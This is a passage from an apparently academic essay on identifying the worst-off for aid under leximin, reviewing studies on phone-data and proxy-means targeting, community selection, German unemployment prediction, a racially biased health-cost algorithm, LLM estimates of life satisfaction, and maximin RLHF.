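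*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with the alternatives. The table gives the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed in the rural programme and in a simulated national one.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
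| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | | 40% |
| Proxy means test | | 37% |

The paper's abstract reports that phone data reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with the geographic options, and increased them by 9–35% compared with methods that need a full registry of households. These are relative changes. Compared with the geographic options, the error rate fell from 52% to 50% at the low end of the range and from 67% to 53% at the high end. Compared with the registry methods, it rose from 46% to 50% at the low end and from 37% to 50% at the high end. In the national simulation, phone data did slightly worse than paying agricultural workers, which would have missed 48% of the poorest.

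The two columns also use different definitions of poverty. The national simulation used measured consumption. For the rural programme, Aiken and colleagues had only a phone survey, so they identified the poorest 29% with a proxy means test that explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. The 53% therefore measures how often the phone model differed from another prediction. If Rosa's family had a cement floor and a motorcycle but no money for food, the proxy means test might count them as not poor, and a phone model that selected them would appear wrong.

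The model also needed frequent updating. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10–14%, a loss nearly as large as the gain from using phone data instead of the geographic methods.

The model's score made no difference for many people because they never registered. By one estimate, about 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those eventually succeeded. If these steps were independent of each other and of the model's 47% success rate, about 14% of the poorest people would have received money. Applicants also needed access to a phone, and in rural areas 71% of men but only 33% of women owned one. A better algorithm would not reach someone who has no phone and no help from relatives, and such a person is quite likely to be among the worst-off.

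### Comparing phones, surveys and neighbours

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared phone data with a proxy means test and community selection. In Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh, they measured the consumption of about 5,000 households and obtained phone records from all four operators. They also held meetings in 180 neighbourhoods, where 12 to 25 residents identified the poorest fifth of households. They fitted the phone-data method and the proxy means test on three-quarters of the surveyed households and tested all the methods on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. The November 2025 version of the paper gives these results.

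| Method | Rank correlation with consumption | Share of the poorest 21% found |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.65 | 52% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 0.51 | 42% |
| Index of household assets | 0.46 | 40% |
| Private ratings by neighbours and the household itself | 0.32 | 31% |
| Phone data | 0.23 | 32% |
| Community meeting | 0.15 | 26% |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 21% |

The proxy means test was probably better than most used in practice. It used 45 traits, including some that applicants might easily hide, and its data were as recent as the consumption figures. Compared with this test, phone data did much worse in Cox's Bazar than in Togo, perhaps because Cox's Bazar is small and fairly uniform, while the Togo survey covered the whole country. Adding phone data or the community's rankings to the test did not improve it.

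About 6% of households had no usable phone score, and Aiken and colleagues ranked them last for aid. This did little harm in Bangladesh, where households without phones were on average slightly better off than the others. In a place where the poorest have no phones, ranking them last would exclude the people who come first under leximin.

Phone data was cheap. All the statistical methods needed a consumption survey, which cost $46,600, but scoring each additional household from phone data then cost almost nothing. Visiting a household for a proxy means test cost $1.25 in Bangladesh and about $4 in a typical published study. A community ranking cost $2.33 per household. An agency with a budget of $5 million and 100,000 households to screen could give each of 21,000 households $236 using phone data, or $229 using the proxy means test.

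To weigh accuracy against cost, Aiken and colleagues added up a measure of each household's utility based on its consumption $c_i$:

$$V = \sum_i \frac{c_i^{1-\sigma}}{1-\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 3$$

With $\sigma = 3$, an extra dollar counts eight times as much for a household with half the consumption. With this weighting, the proxy means test achieved 58.5% of the gain from perfect, costless selection in Bangladesh, compared with 45.1% for phone data, 38.8% for community meetings and 32.6% for random choice. In Togo, where screening cost more and phone data were more accurate, phone data did slightly better than the proxy means test, at 68.1% against 65.7%.

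Phone data are most attractive when the budget per household screened is small. If a visit costs $4, phone data do better than visits when that budget is below about $15 on the Bangladeshi figures, or about $51 on the Togolese ones. Of 95 countries in a World Bank database, 10 have cash-assistance budgets below the $15 threshold and 66 have budgets above the $51 threshold.

As $\sigma$ rises, the sum's ranking of outcomes approaches leximin's, as with the exponential sum described earlier. Aiken and colleagues found that the proxy means test outperforms phone data at very high values of $\sigma$, even in Togo. Someone who gives near-absolute priority to the worst-off should therefore be willing to pay more for accuracy than these budget thresholds suggest.

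### Errors in measured consumption

All these error rates treat measured consumption as the truth, although households forget purchases and an interview may fall in an unusual week. Random errors of this kind make a good test look worse than it is. If they are unrelated to the test's errors,

$$\text{correlation with measured consumption} = \text{correlation with true consumption} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

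If the reliability of measured consumption is 0.8, for instance, a test that correlates at 0.65 with measured consumption would correlate at 0.73 with true consumption.

To check whether random survey error explained the mistakes in identifying poor households, Brown and colleagues averaged each household's consumption over repeated surveys in five countries. When they selected the lowest-scoring 20%, the error rate fell in Malawi and Tanzania but rose in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda. Random error therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the mistakes, though averaging so few surveys doesn't remove all of it.

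Errors can also be systematic. Earlier research found that surveys tend to overstate low consumption relative to high consumption, so the gap between poor and rich is already too narrow in the data used to fit the regression. Gazeaud (2020), in *A very poor means test?*, used an experiment that randomly assigned eight versions of a consumption questionnaire to more than 4,000 households in Tanzania. With a fixed poverty line of $1.25 a day, tests based on the other versions made 10–34% more errors than tests based on the most careful one. When the aim was to find the poorest 30%, the differences were small and not statistically significant. This is reassuring for leximin because it suggests that questionnaire flaws mainly distort the predicted level of consumption, not the order of households.

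Even a perfect consumption figure would be only a proxy for welfare. If the man with a costly illness pays for his own treatment, a survey that counts medical spending as consumption will make him look better off because he is ill. A method that correctly identified him as badly off would then score lower on accuracy.

### Deprived people in households that aren't poor

Leximin compares individuals, but consumption surveys usually measure a household's total consumption and divide it by the number of members. Suppose a husband consumes $6.50 a day and his wife $1.50, an average of $4, while the couple next door consume $3 each. A programme that measured household consumption exactly would still direct help to the couple next door, although the wife is the poorest of the four.

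Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2019), in *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children are Not Found in Poor Households*, studied how often household data miss deprived people. They used nutrition because surveys can record it for each person, whereas few surveys measure individual consumption. Across 30 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest 20% of households, and about half lived outside the poorest 40%. If undernutrition were unrelated to household wealth, the figures would be 80% and 60%. Searching the poorest fifth of households would therefore find only slightly more of these women and children than searching the same number of households at random.

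Unequal sharing within households is part of the explanation. Many undernourished women and children lived in households whose male head was not underweight. But when Brown and colleagues gave every member the household's average nutritional status, many of the undernourished were still in households that weren't poor. They suggest that families in the same deprived area face similar health risks, whether or not they are poor.

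Being underweight isn't the same as having low welfare, since a thin child in a loving family may be better off than a well-fed child who is beaten. The finding still matters for any agency that ranks households, because it would hold even if the agency knew every household's wealth exactly. To reach these people, an agency would need to collect information about each person or help nearly everyone in an area.

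### Whom communities choose

Neighbours may know things that officials cannot see, such as who is ill or who no longer receives money from a son abroad. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages that compared a proxy means test with meetings where villagers ranked everyone from richest to poorest. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) examines community targeting in two larger programmes. The first was an experiment with payments worth almost $1,000 per household over six years, in which villagers started from a government list and could change it. The second was a national programme during the pandemic that reached over 8 million households.

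In all three cases the communities favoured people with low consumption, but somewhat less strongly than a proxy means test would have. The households they chose had higher consumption than those a test would have chosen, by about 6% in the original experiment, 10% in the second and 13% in the national programme. For the national programme, Sumarto and colleagues could only simulate the test, using more up-to-date data than a real agency would have. They also report that in the original experiment communities made slightly more errors than the test overall but were better at identifying the very poorest, which may matter more for leximin than the average.

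Among households with the same measured consumption, communities in all three programmes were more likely to choose widows and families who spent a large share of their budget on food. In the two larger programmes they also favoured people who had been ill. Sumarto and colleagues argue that villagers were applying their own idea of poverty, not simply making mistakes or helping the well connected. Before the selection in the first two programmes, interviewers asked people to rank their neighbours by how well off they were. The households that communities chose ranked lower than those the test chose.

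This is good evidence that the meetings reflected a widely shared view, but weaker evidence that the view was correct, because the same villagers supplied both the choices and the rankings, and a common prejudice would affect both. Errors in measured consumption could also explain the preference for widows more simply. If widows tend to be poorer than their survey answers indicate, neighbours who cared only about true consumption would still choose them more often than the survey figures seem to justify.

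In Bangladesh the case for local knowledge was weaker. Community meetings again favoured widows and widowers, but they predicted consumption poorly, and the proxy means test was better than the meetings at predicting how people compared themselves with their neighbours. Private ratings predicted both measures better than the meetings did, partly because they included people's ratings of themselves. Without those, the correlation with consumption fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Some information may have been lost in public discussion.

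Rankings from separate meetings also can't show whether the poorest family in one neighbourhood is worse off than the poorest in another, which leximin requires if one agency serves both. This was not the main problem in Bangladesh, since the meetings were still the least accurate of the three main methods when Aiken and colleagues looked for the poorest households only within each neighbourhood.

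If villagers choose a widow over a couple with slightly lower consumption per person, all these studies count it as an error. The villagers may be wrong, or the widow may be worse off because she has nobody to rely on when she falls ill. Researchers could learn more by following widows and other people with the same measured consumption for several years, and recording how often each goes hungry, falls into debt or goes without treatment.

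## Administrative records and the value of better prediction

Where governments and companies keep detailed records, they can predict who is badly off without home visits. An employment office already has each jobseeker's work history, and a health insurer has a record of every bill. These organizations still have to choose between spending money on better predictions and on helping more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) works out when each is worth more.

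### Better predictions or more places

In their model, an agency wants to reach the worst-off share $\beta$ of a population but has places for only a share $\alpha$ of the population. It gives the places to the people with the lowest predicted welfare. The programme's value $V$ is the share of the worst-off group that gets a place. Giving places to people outside that group does no harm except by using up capacity.

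If welfare and the prediction errors are normally distributed, the value depends on only three numbers:

$$V(\alpha, \beta, R^2) = \frac{\Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\, \Phi^{-1}(\beta);\, \sqrt{R^2}\big)}{\beta}$$

$R^2$ is again the share of the variation in welfare that the predictions explain, and $\Phi_2(a, b; c)$ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation $c$ fall below $a$ and $b$. The prediction-access ratio then compares two equal steps, one in capacity and one in accuracy:

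$$\text{ratio} = \frac{V(\alpha + \Delta, \beta, R^2) - V(\alpha, \beta, R^2)}{V(\alpha, \beta, R^2 + \Delta) - V(\alpha, \beta, R^2)}$$

The table applies these formulas to an agency that wants to reach the worst-off 15% and has places for 15%, with steps of 0.1.

| $R^2$ now | Share reached now | With $R^2$ higher by 0.1 | With places for 25% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 28% | 25% | 0.7 |
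| 0.15 | 32% | 38% | 47% | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 100% | 96% | 0.8 |

Improving prediction is the better option in the first and last rows, which is why Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call it "a first and last-mile effort". The first 0.1 of $R^2$ raises the correlation between prediction and welfare from 0 to 0.32, while going from 0.15 to 0.25 raises it only from 0.39 to 0.5. When $R^2$ is near 1, the size of the remaining errors is what matters. Going from 0.9 to 1 removes errors with a standard deviation equal to 32% of welfare's, while going from 0.15 to 0.25 reduces that percentage only from 92% to 87%.

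Most real systems have intermediate predictive accuracy. The paper proves that a small increase in capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in $R^2$ whenever $R^2$ is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and there are no more places than people in the group. The advantage of adding places becomes very large when places are scarce. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are in the target group, the town can help ten people, and seven of those it picks belong to the group. With perfect prediction the town would reach three more members of the group, whereas with ten more places it would reach about seven more.

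These figures compare equal steps in capacity and $R^2$, which rarely cost the same. In the middle row, the agency should pay up to 2.3 times as much for ten points of capacity as for 0.1 of $R^2$, so if the extra places cost four times as much as the better model, the model is the better buy. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tested that cost ratio and found that expanding capacity is still the better choice when places are very scarce, but over a smaller range of cases.

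### Long-term unemployment in Germany

They then tested the theory on a 2% sample of German labour market records. They predicted how long newly unemployed people would stay out of work from their age and other personal characteristics, work history and last job. The data covered 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on periods that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on those that began in 2015. The gap matters because an office can't train a model on a period of unemployment until it knows how long that period lasted.

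The model reached an $R^2$ of only 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of the periods lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. With places for 10% of jobseekers, the office would have reached 28% of these cases, and with places for 25% it would have reached 56%. The normal model gives 47% for the second figure, which is somewhat too low. To reach three-quarters of the group, the office would have needed places for roughly 40% of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the group's own share. This difference stayed about the same when the target group was larger or smaller.

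The prediction-access ratio also largely matched the theory. With the real model, more places were generally worth more than better predictions. If the office had chosen at random, better predictions would have been worth more once it had places for at least 10% of jobseekers.

A much simpler model, a decision tree that sorts each person by at most four questions and fits on one sheet of paper, did almost as well. Its $R^2$ was about 0.05 lower, and it reached 1–8% fewer of the target group. An office could make up the difference by adding a few places, and caseworkers could see why someone was selected.

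To simulate better predictions, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues moved every prediction the same fraction of the way towards the truth. Real improvements are less even. The complex model, for instance, was especially good at telling longer periods of unemployment apart, which matters more to someone who cares most about the worst cases. The researchers also counted every period longer than 24 months as 24 months, so the test can't show whether a model can tell someone out of work for two years from someone out of work for five.

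### Reaching one person instead of a share

Helping the worst-off share of a population is easier than following leximin. An office that reaches 75 of the 100 worst-off people does well by the measure above, but it may still miss the worst-off person, whom leximin puts first.

Suppose there are 100 applicants and predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.15, as in Germany. By a rough calculation with the same normal model, the worst-off applicant has the lowest prediction only about 7% of the time. With 15 places, the chance of including that person rises to about 47%, and it takes about 37 places to reach 75%. More places therefore help with leximin too, because the lowest level of welfare rises if the worst-off person is among those helped and nobody else is at the same level.

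The theorem about scarce places doesn't apply to leximin, because it assumes the target group is much larger than the number of places. Under leximin the target group is often one person, so a single place would be enough if predictions were perfect.

Later work suggests that accuracy becomes more valuable as priority for the poorest increases. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cash programme using survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. The programme had poverty surveys for 20% of households and could pay 5%. It could spend more on surveys, at $13 each, or on payments of $100. When the aim was to reach as many poor households as possible, paying another 1% of households did far more good than surveying another 1% but cost about eight times as much, and the programme's existing balance was about right. When gains to poorer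 households were weighted more heavily, using the same formula as the Bangladeshi study of phone data, the programme should have spent less on payments and more on surveys, and a new programme should have put much of its initial budget into surveys.

The case for surveys is probably even stronger under leximin. But in this study, better prediction meant collecting data on households the programme knew nothing about, whereas the German office already had records on everyone and could only try to use them better. In the same paper's further analysis of the German records, jobseekers' past dealings with the employment agency provided nearly all the useful information, and adding other kinds of records helped little.

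### Individuals or neighbourhoods

An agency can also skip individual predictions and help everyone in the worst-off places. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares the two approaches in a model where people live in units such as neighbourhoods or school districts. The agency can learn for free roughly how well off each unit is, but it has to pay for individual predictions out of its grant budget. In this model, individual prediction does better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high.

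Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have 100 residents each, and a grant helps badly-off people but does nothing for comfortable ones. Predicting perfectly who is badly off costs as much as 20 grants. The table shows how many badly-off people each approach reaches.

| Badly off in North and South | Budget, in grants | By neighbourhood, North first | By individual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
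| 90 and 10 | 30 | 27 | 10 |
| 90 and 10 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 and 10 | 180 | 98 | 100 |
| 60 and 40 | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| 60 and 40 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 60 and 40 | 180 | 92 | 100 |

Helping everyone in North wastes grants on its comfortable residents, who make up 10% of the neighbourhood in the unequal town and 40% in the other. Prediction uses money that could fund grants, taking two-thirds of a budget of 30 grants but only a fifth of a budget of 100. In the third row, prediction does better despite high inequality because the budget is large enough to help nearly everyone. The theorems favouring neighbourhood targeting don't cover budgets that large.

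With many units, whose shares of comfortable people are evenly spread around an average of $\bar\rho$, the unit-level approach does at least as well whenever

$$\frac{p}{B} \ge \bar\rho\,\big(1 - g\,(1 - B/C)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the price of prediction, $B$ the budget, $C$ the cost of helping everyone, and $g$ a measure of inequality between units, from 0 to 1. Prediction has to be cheaper to compete when inequality is higher or the budget is smaller.

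Shirali and colleagues illustrated this with household incomes in American school districts, assuming that prediction took 20% of the budget and that each district could leave out its best-off 30% of students. The unit-level approach did better in selected districts around Los Angeles and in New York State, but worse in Utah, where inequality between districts was about a quarter of New York's.

Their aim was to maximise total welfare. In the basic model, a grant adds the same amount to anyone below a certain level, so reaching the worst-off person counts no more than reaching someone just below that level. In the unequal town with 100 grants, the neighbourhood approach reaches ten more people than individual prediction, but none of the ten badly off residents of South. If the worst-off person lives there, individual prediction is better under leximin.

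*Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) compares ways of sending canvassers to tell tenants at risk of eviction about available help. It finds a large advantage for individual prediction over targeting neighbourhoods, even in St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. In one scenario for St. Louis County, a visit cut the chance of eviction by 30%, and the budget covered visits to every property in three neighbourhoods. Visiting whole neighbourhoods prevented 12 expected evictions, while visiting the properties with high predicted risk prevented 67.

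The results differ partly because the studies count different costs. Mashiat and colleagues included the cost of the canvassers' travel but not of making the predictions. They also argue that Shirali and colleagues had already built some individual targeting into the unit-level approach by letting each unit leave out its best-off members, which canvassers who knock on every door can't do.

The other reason is that eviction risk was more scattered than the city's segregation suggests. The model classed only 8.5% of properties as high-risk. Neighbourhoods can differ greatly in risk and still be a poor guide to who needs help. For example, if North had 20 people at risk and South had 5, a budget of 25 grants spent at random in North would reach about five people at risk, while free and perfect prediction would reach all 25.

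*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) extends the model of Shirali and colleagues to agencies that have to pay for data and protect people's privacy. It also finds that the unit-level approach does better when budgets are small, data are expensive and inequality is high, and adds that the same is true when individuals are hard to predict. The strength of the privacy protection made little difference to which approach was better. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows that high inequality or a large budget can make it better to help people now than to wait for more accurate predictions.

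The mechanism still holds after these later papers, but it applies in fewer cases. The case for neighbourhoods is strongest when prediction is expensive and much weaker where the records and the model already exist, as they did in St. Louis.

### When the records measure the wrong thing

The predictions discussed so far were of the right quantity but inaccurate. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an American algorithm that was accurate but predicted the wrong quantity. Health systems used it to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

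The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered enrolling anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

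The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic entry, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, so the gap wasn't just a difference in how many diagnoses doctors had recorded.

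The explanation is that Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

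They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what the models predicted. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
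| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, while that group's share of all costs fell by only 4.4 percentage points. Someone who judged the models by how well they found expensive patients would have preferred the one that predicted cost.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions from the same score bands would have raised that share to 26.9%.

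The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to keep working together on better measures of health for a future version.

Even the better targets are proxies. A count of chronic conditions gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people who have trouble getting care.

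Need may also be the wrong target if the aim is to do the most good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses an American study in which predicted time out of work was generally unrelated to how much people benefited from employment services. This matters less for leximin, which favours helping the worst-off person however small the benefit, but there must be some benefit, and a high risk score doesn't guarantee one.

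Predicting the wrong target more accurately can make mistakes more common, just as extra readings did with a fixed error. Suppose Tessa is sicker than Victor, but her care will cost $1,800 less because she can't get time off to see specialists. If their cost predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of $5,000, Tessa's predicted cost is higher than Victor's about 40% of the time. If a better model cuts the standard deviation to $1,000, hers is higher only about 10% of the time.

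If the hospital added enough places for both patients, Tessa would get one whichever model it used. In the normal model, suppose an agency perfectly predicts a proxy whose correlation with welfare is 0.6. With places for 15% of people, it reaches only 45% of the worst-off 15%. Better prediction of the proxy cannot raise that figure, but places for 25% would raise it to 62%. A larger programme can still leave out some groups disproportionately. In the hospital data, Black patients were underrepresented at every cutoff above the 50th percentile, so a larger programme would have reached more of them but still required them to be sicker than White patients to get in.

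## Experiments with AI estimates of welfare and maximin training

The hospital algorithm predicted a proxy, cost, but AI developers also have two more direct kinds of estimate. A language model can estimate people's life satisfaction from descriptions of them, and a reward model can score how much a group favours an answer. Both are cheap enough to cover people whom no interviewer will visit, but leximin can use them only if they rank people correctly.

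### Language models that predict life satisfaction

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on World Values Survey answers given between 2017 and 2022 by 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The researchers turned each person's answers about income, health, education, work, perceived freedom, country and other matters into a short description. They asked each model to rate that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and compared the rating with the person's own.

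The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may well do better.

On average, GPT-4o mini and Llama missed people's answers by 1.57 points and Gemma by 1.80, with Claude in between. An ordinary linear regression missed by 1.37. The comparison favours the regression because it was trained on 80% of the survey, while the language models had no special training for the task. Still, an agency that already has a large survey would do better with the regression than with any of these models.

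Much of the 1.37-point error is probably due to noise in the answers. If the answers are as noisy as Benjamin and colleagues estimated for their American sample, even someone who knew everyone's true satisfaction would miss them by about 1.4 points. The language models' extra error may therefore be a large share of the error that better prediction could remove.

All the methods, including the regression, made their largest errors for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, and the problem was worse for the language models. Imperfect predictions tend to be less spread out than the true values, as with the proxy means tests. But the language models also gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four gave too much weight to education as well.

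The models' predictions also varied less between countries than people's reported satisfaction did. After adjusting for individual characteristics, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that reported satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The predictions typically ranged from 0.5 below to 0.5 above, and Llama's ranged only from 0.2 below to 0.2 above.

This can put two people in the wrong order. Suppose one lives in the most satisfied country but has a low income, which lowers satisfaction by half a point. The other lives in the least satisfied country and doesn't have a low income, but is otherwise the same. The second person typically reports being 2.6 points less satisfied. Even if Llama estimates the effect of income correctly, it will rank the first person as worse off, because the largest difference it estimates between countries is only 0.4 points.

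Some of the flattening might be harmless. People in Mexico and Colombia report more satisfaction than their circumstances predict, and people in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe report less. If part of that gap comes from how people in different countries use the scale, model estimates that miss this part could be closer to true welfare than the survey answers are. The study can't test this because it treats people's own ratings as the truth.

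Errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. One reason may be that the internet text used to train the models comes mostly from richer countries. In less developed countries, satisfaction rises more steeply with income, but the models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere, so they understated how much poverty matters where it is most common.

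Claude predicted that people in four African countries were about as satisfied as Americans, or more so. When the researchers told it that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions, its errors there fell substantially, though a gap remained. Its predictions for other parts of the world also changed, although the statement gave no details about them.

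Pataranutaporn and colleagues also argue that the models rely on similar wording instead of understanding. They gave the models fabricated research papers in which, for example, listening to unicorn voices raised life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion lowered it. They then asked about people with intermediate habits, such as keeping a dragon as a pet. Predictions from GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually from one extreme to the other, while Claude's barely moved. I'd be wary of reading much into this, because guessing from the most similar known case is reasonable when there is no other evidence.

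### Training for the group with the lowest reward

Each choice that trains a reward model is between two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The usual model of such choices, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, makes the probability of picking $y_1$ depend on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of picking the better answer, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer fits one reward model to everyone's choices and then trains the language model to give answers with high rewards.

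A single reward model can fail to capture a small group's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* tested this with two groups of simulated users who preferred different kinds of answer. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the second group's, which is worse than random guessing.

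The paper's remedy has four steps:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each person to the one that best predicts their choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle.
3. Calculate each group's expected reward from the language model's current answers, and find the group with the lowest.
4. Adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, then return to step 3.

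The aim is to find the language model $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; E_\pi[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This objective is maximin rather than leximin. Here $r_u(x,y)$ is group $u$'s reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The last term penalizes moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but wordy reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model from 2023, and had GPT-4 play the users and judge the answers. The table shows how often each group's judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, with the minority group second.

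| Training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The first two rows are probably the fairest comparison, because the maximin method also learned its reward models from equally large groups. In that comparison, the minority's advantage is 2 to 8 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, which gives each figure a standard error of about 7 points, so no single difference is convincing, although the direction was the same in all three tests. The results show that the method can serve two clearly distinct, artificial groups, but the tests included no real users and did not measure welfare.

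Later work has been mostly theoretical. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied how errors in each group's rewards affect the final model when the developer knows who belongs to which group. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) introduced a way to train for objectives that favour the lowest reward using less computation. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that if each person makes only one comparison, a population in which nobody cares which answer they get can produce the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Favouring the worst-off requires telling these populations apart. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under some conditions on how preferences vary.

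Dividing people into groups doesn't protect everyone within them. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show that standard reward learning gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Suppose 70% of a group prefer answer 1 by 1 point, and 30% prefer answer 2 by 10 points. Answer 2 is better by 2.3 points on average, but people choose answer 1 about 51% of the time, so the fitted reward model gives answer 1 the higher reward. Maximin training intended to help this group would then push the language model towards answer 1.

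### The arbitrary zero point

Pairwise choices reveal only differences in reward. If a developer adds 3 to all of one group's rewards, the differences within that group stay the same and the reward model fits the choices as well as before. The data therefore can't show whether one group's reward is higher than another's, which is the comparison maximin training makes at step 3. In the earlier theorems' terms, the groups' scales have separate origins.

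A formula from Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, makes the consequence easy to calculate. They propose identifying the group that decides the result of maximin training by finding the lowest value of

$$T_u = E_x\Big[\ln E_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r_u(x,y)/\beta}\big]\Big]$$

$\beta T_u$ is the best score, after the penalty, that training for group $u$ alone could achieve. Adding a constant $c$ to the group's rewards multiplies the exponential by $e^{c/\beta}$, so $T_u$ rises by $c/\beta$. A large enough constant, positive or negative, can therefore move any group out of or into last place.

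The following example is derived from these formulas, not from an experiment. Suppose beginners give a detailed answer a reward of 2 and a short one 0, while experts give the detailed answer 0 and the short one 1. The original model gives each kind of answer half the time, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Constant added | $T$ for beginners | $T$ for experts | Short answers after maximin training |
|---|---|---|---|
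| None | 1.43 | 0.62 | 67% |
| 3 to beginners' rewards | 4.43 | 0.62 | 73% |
| 3 to experts' rewards | 1.43 | 3.62 | 12% |

All three rows fit the same choices equally well. In the second row, experts count as the worst-off and mostly get short answers, while in the last row, beginners count as the worst-off and mostly get detailed ones.

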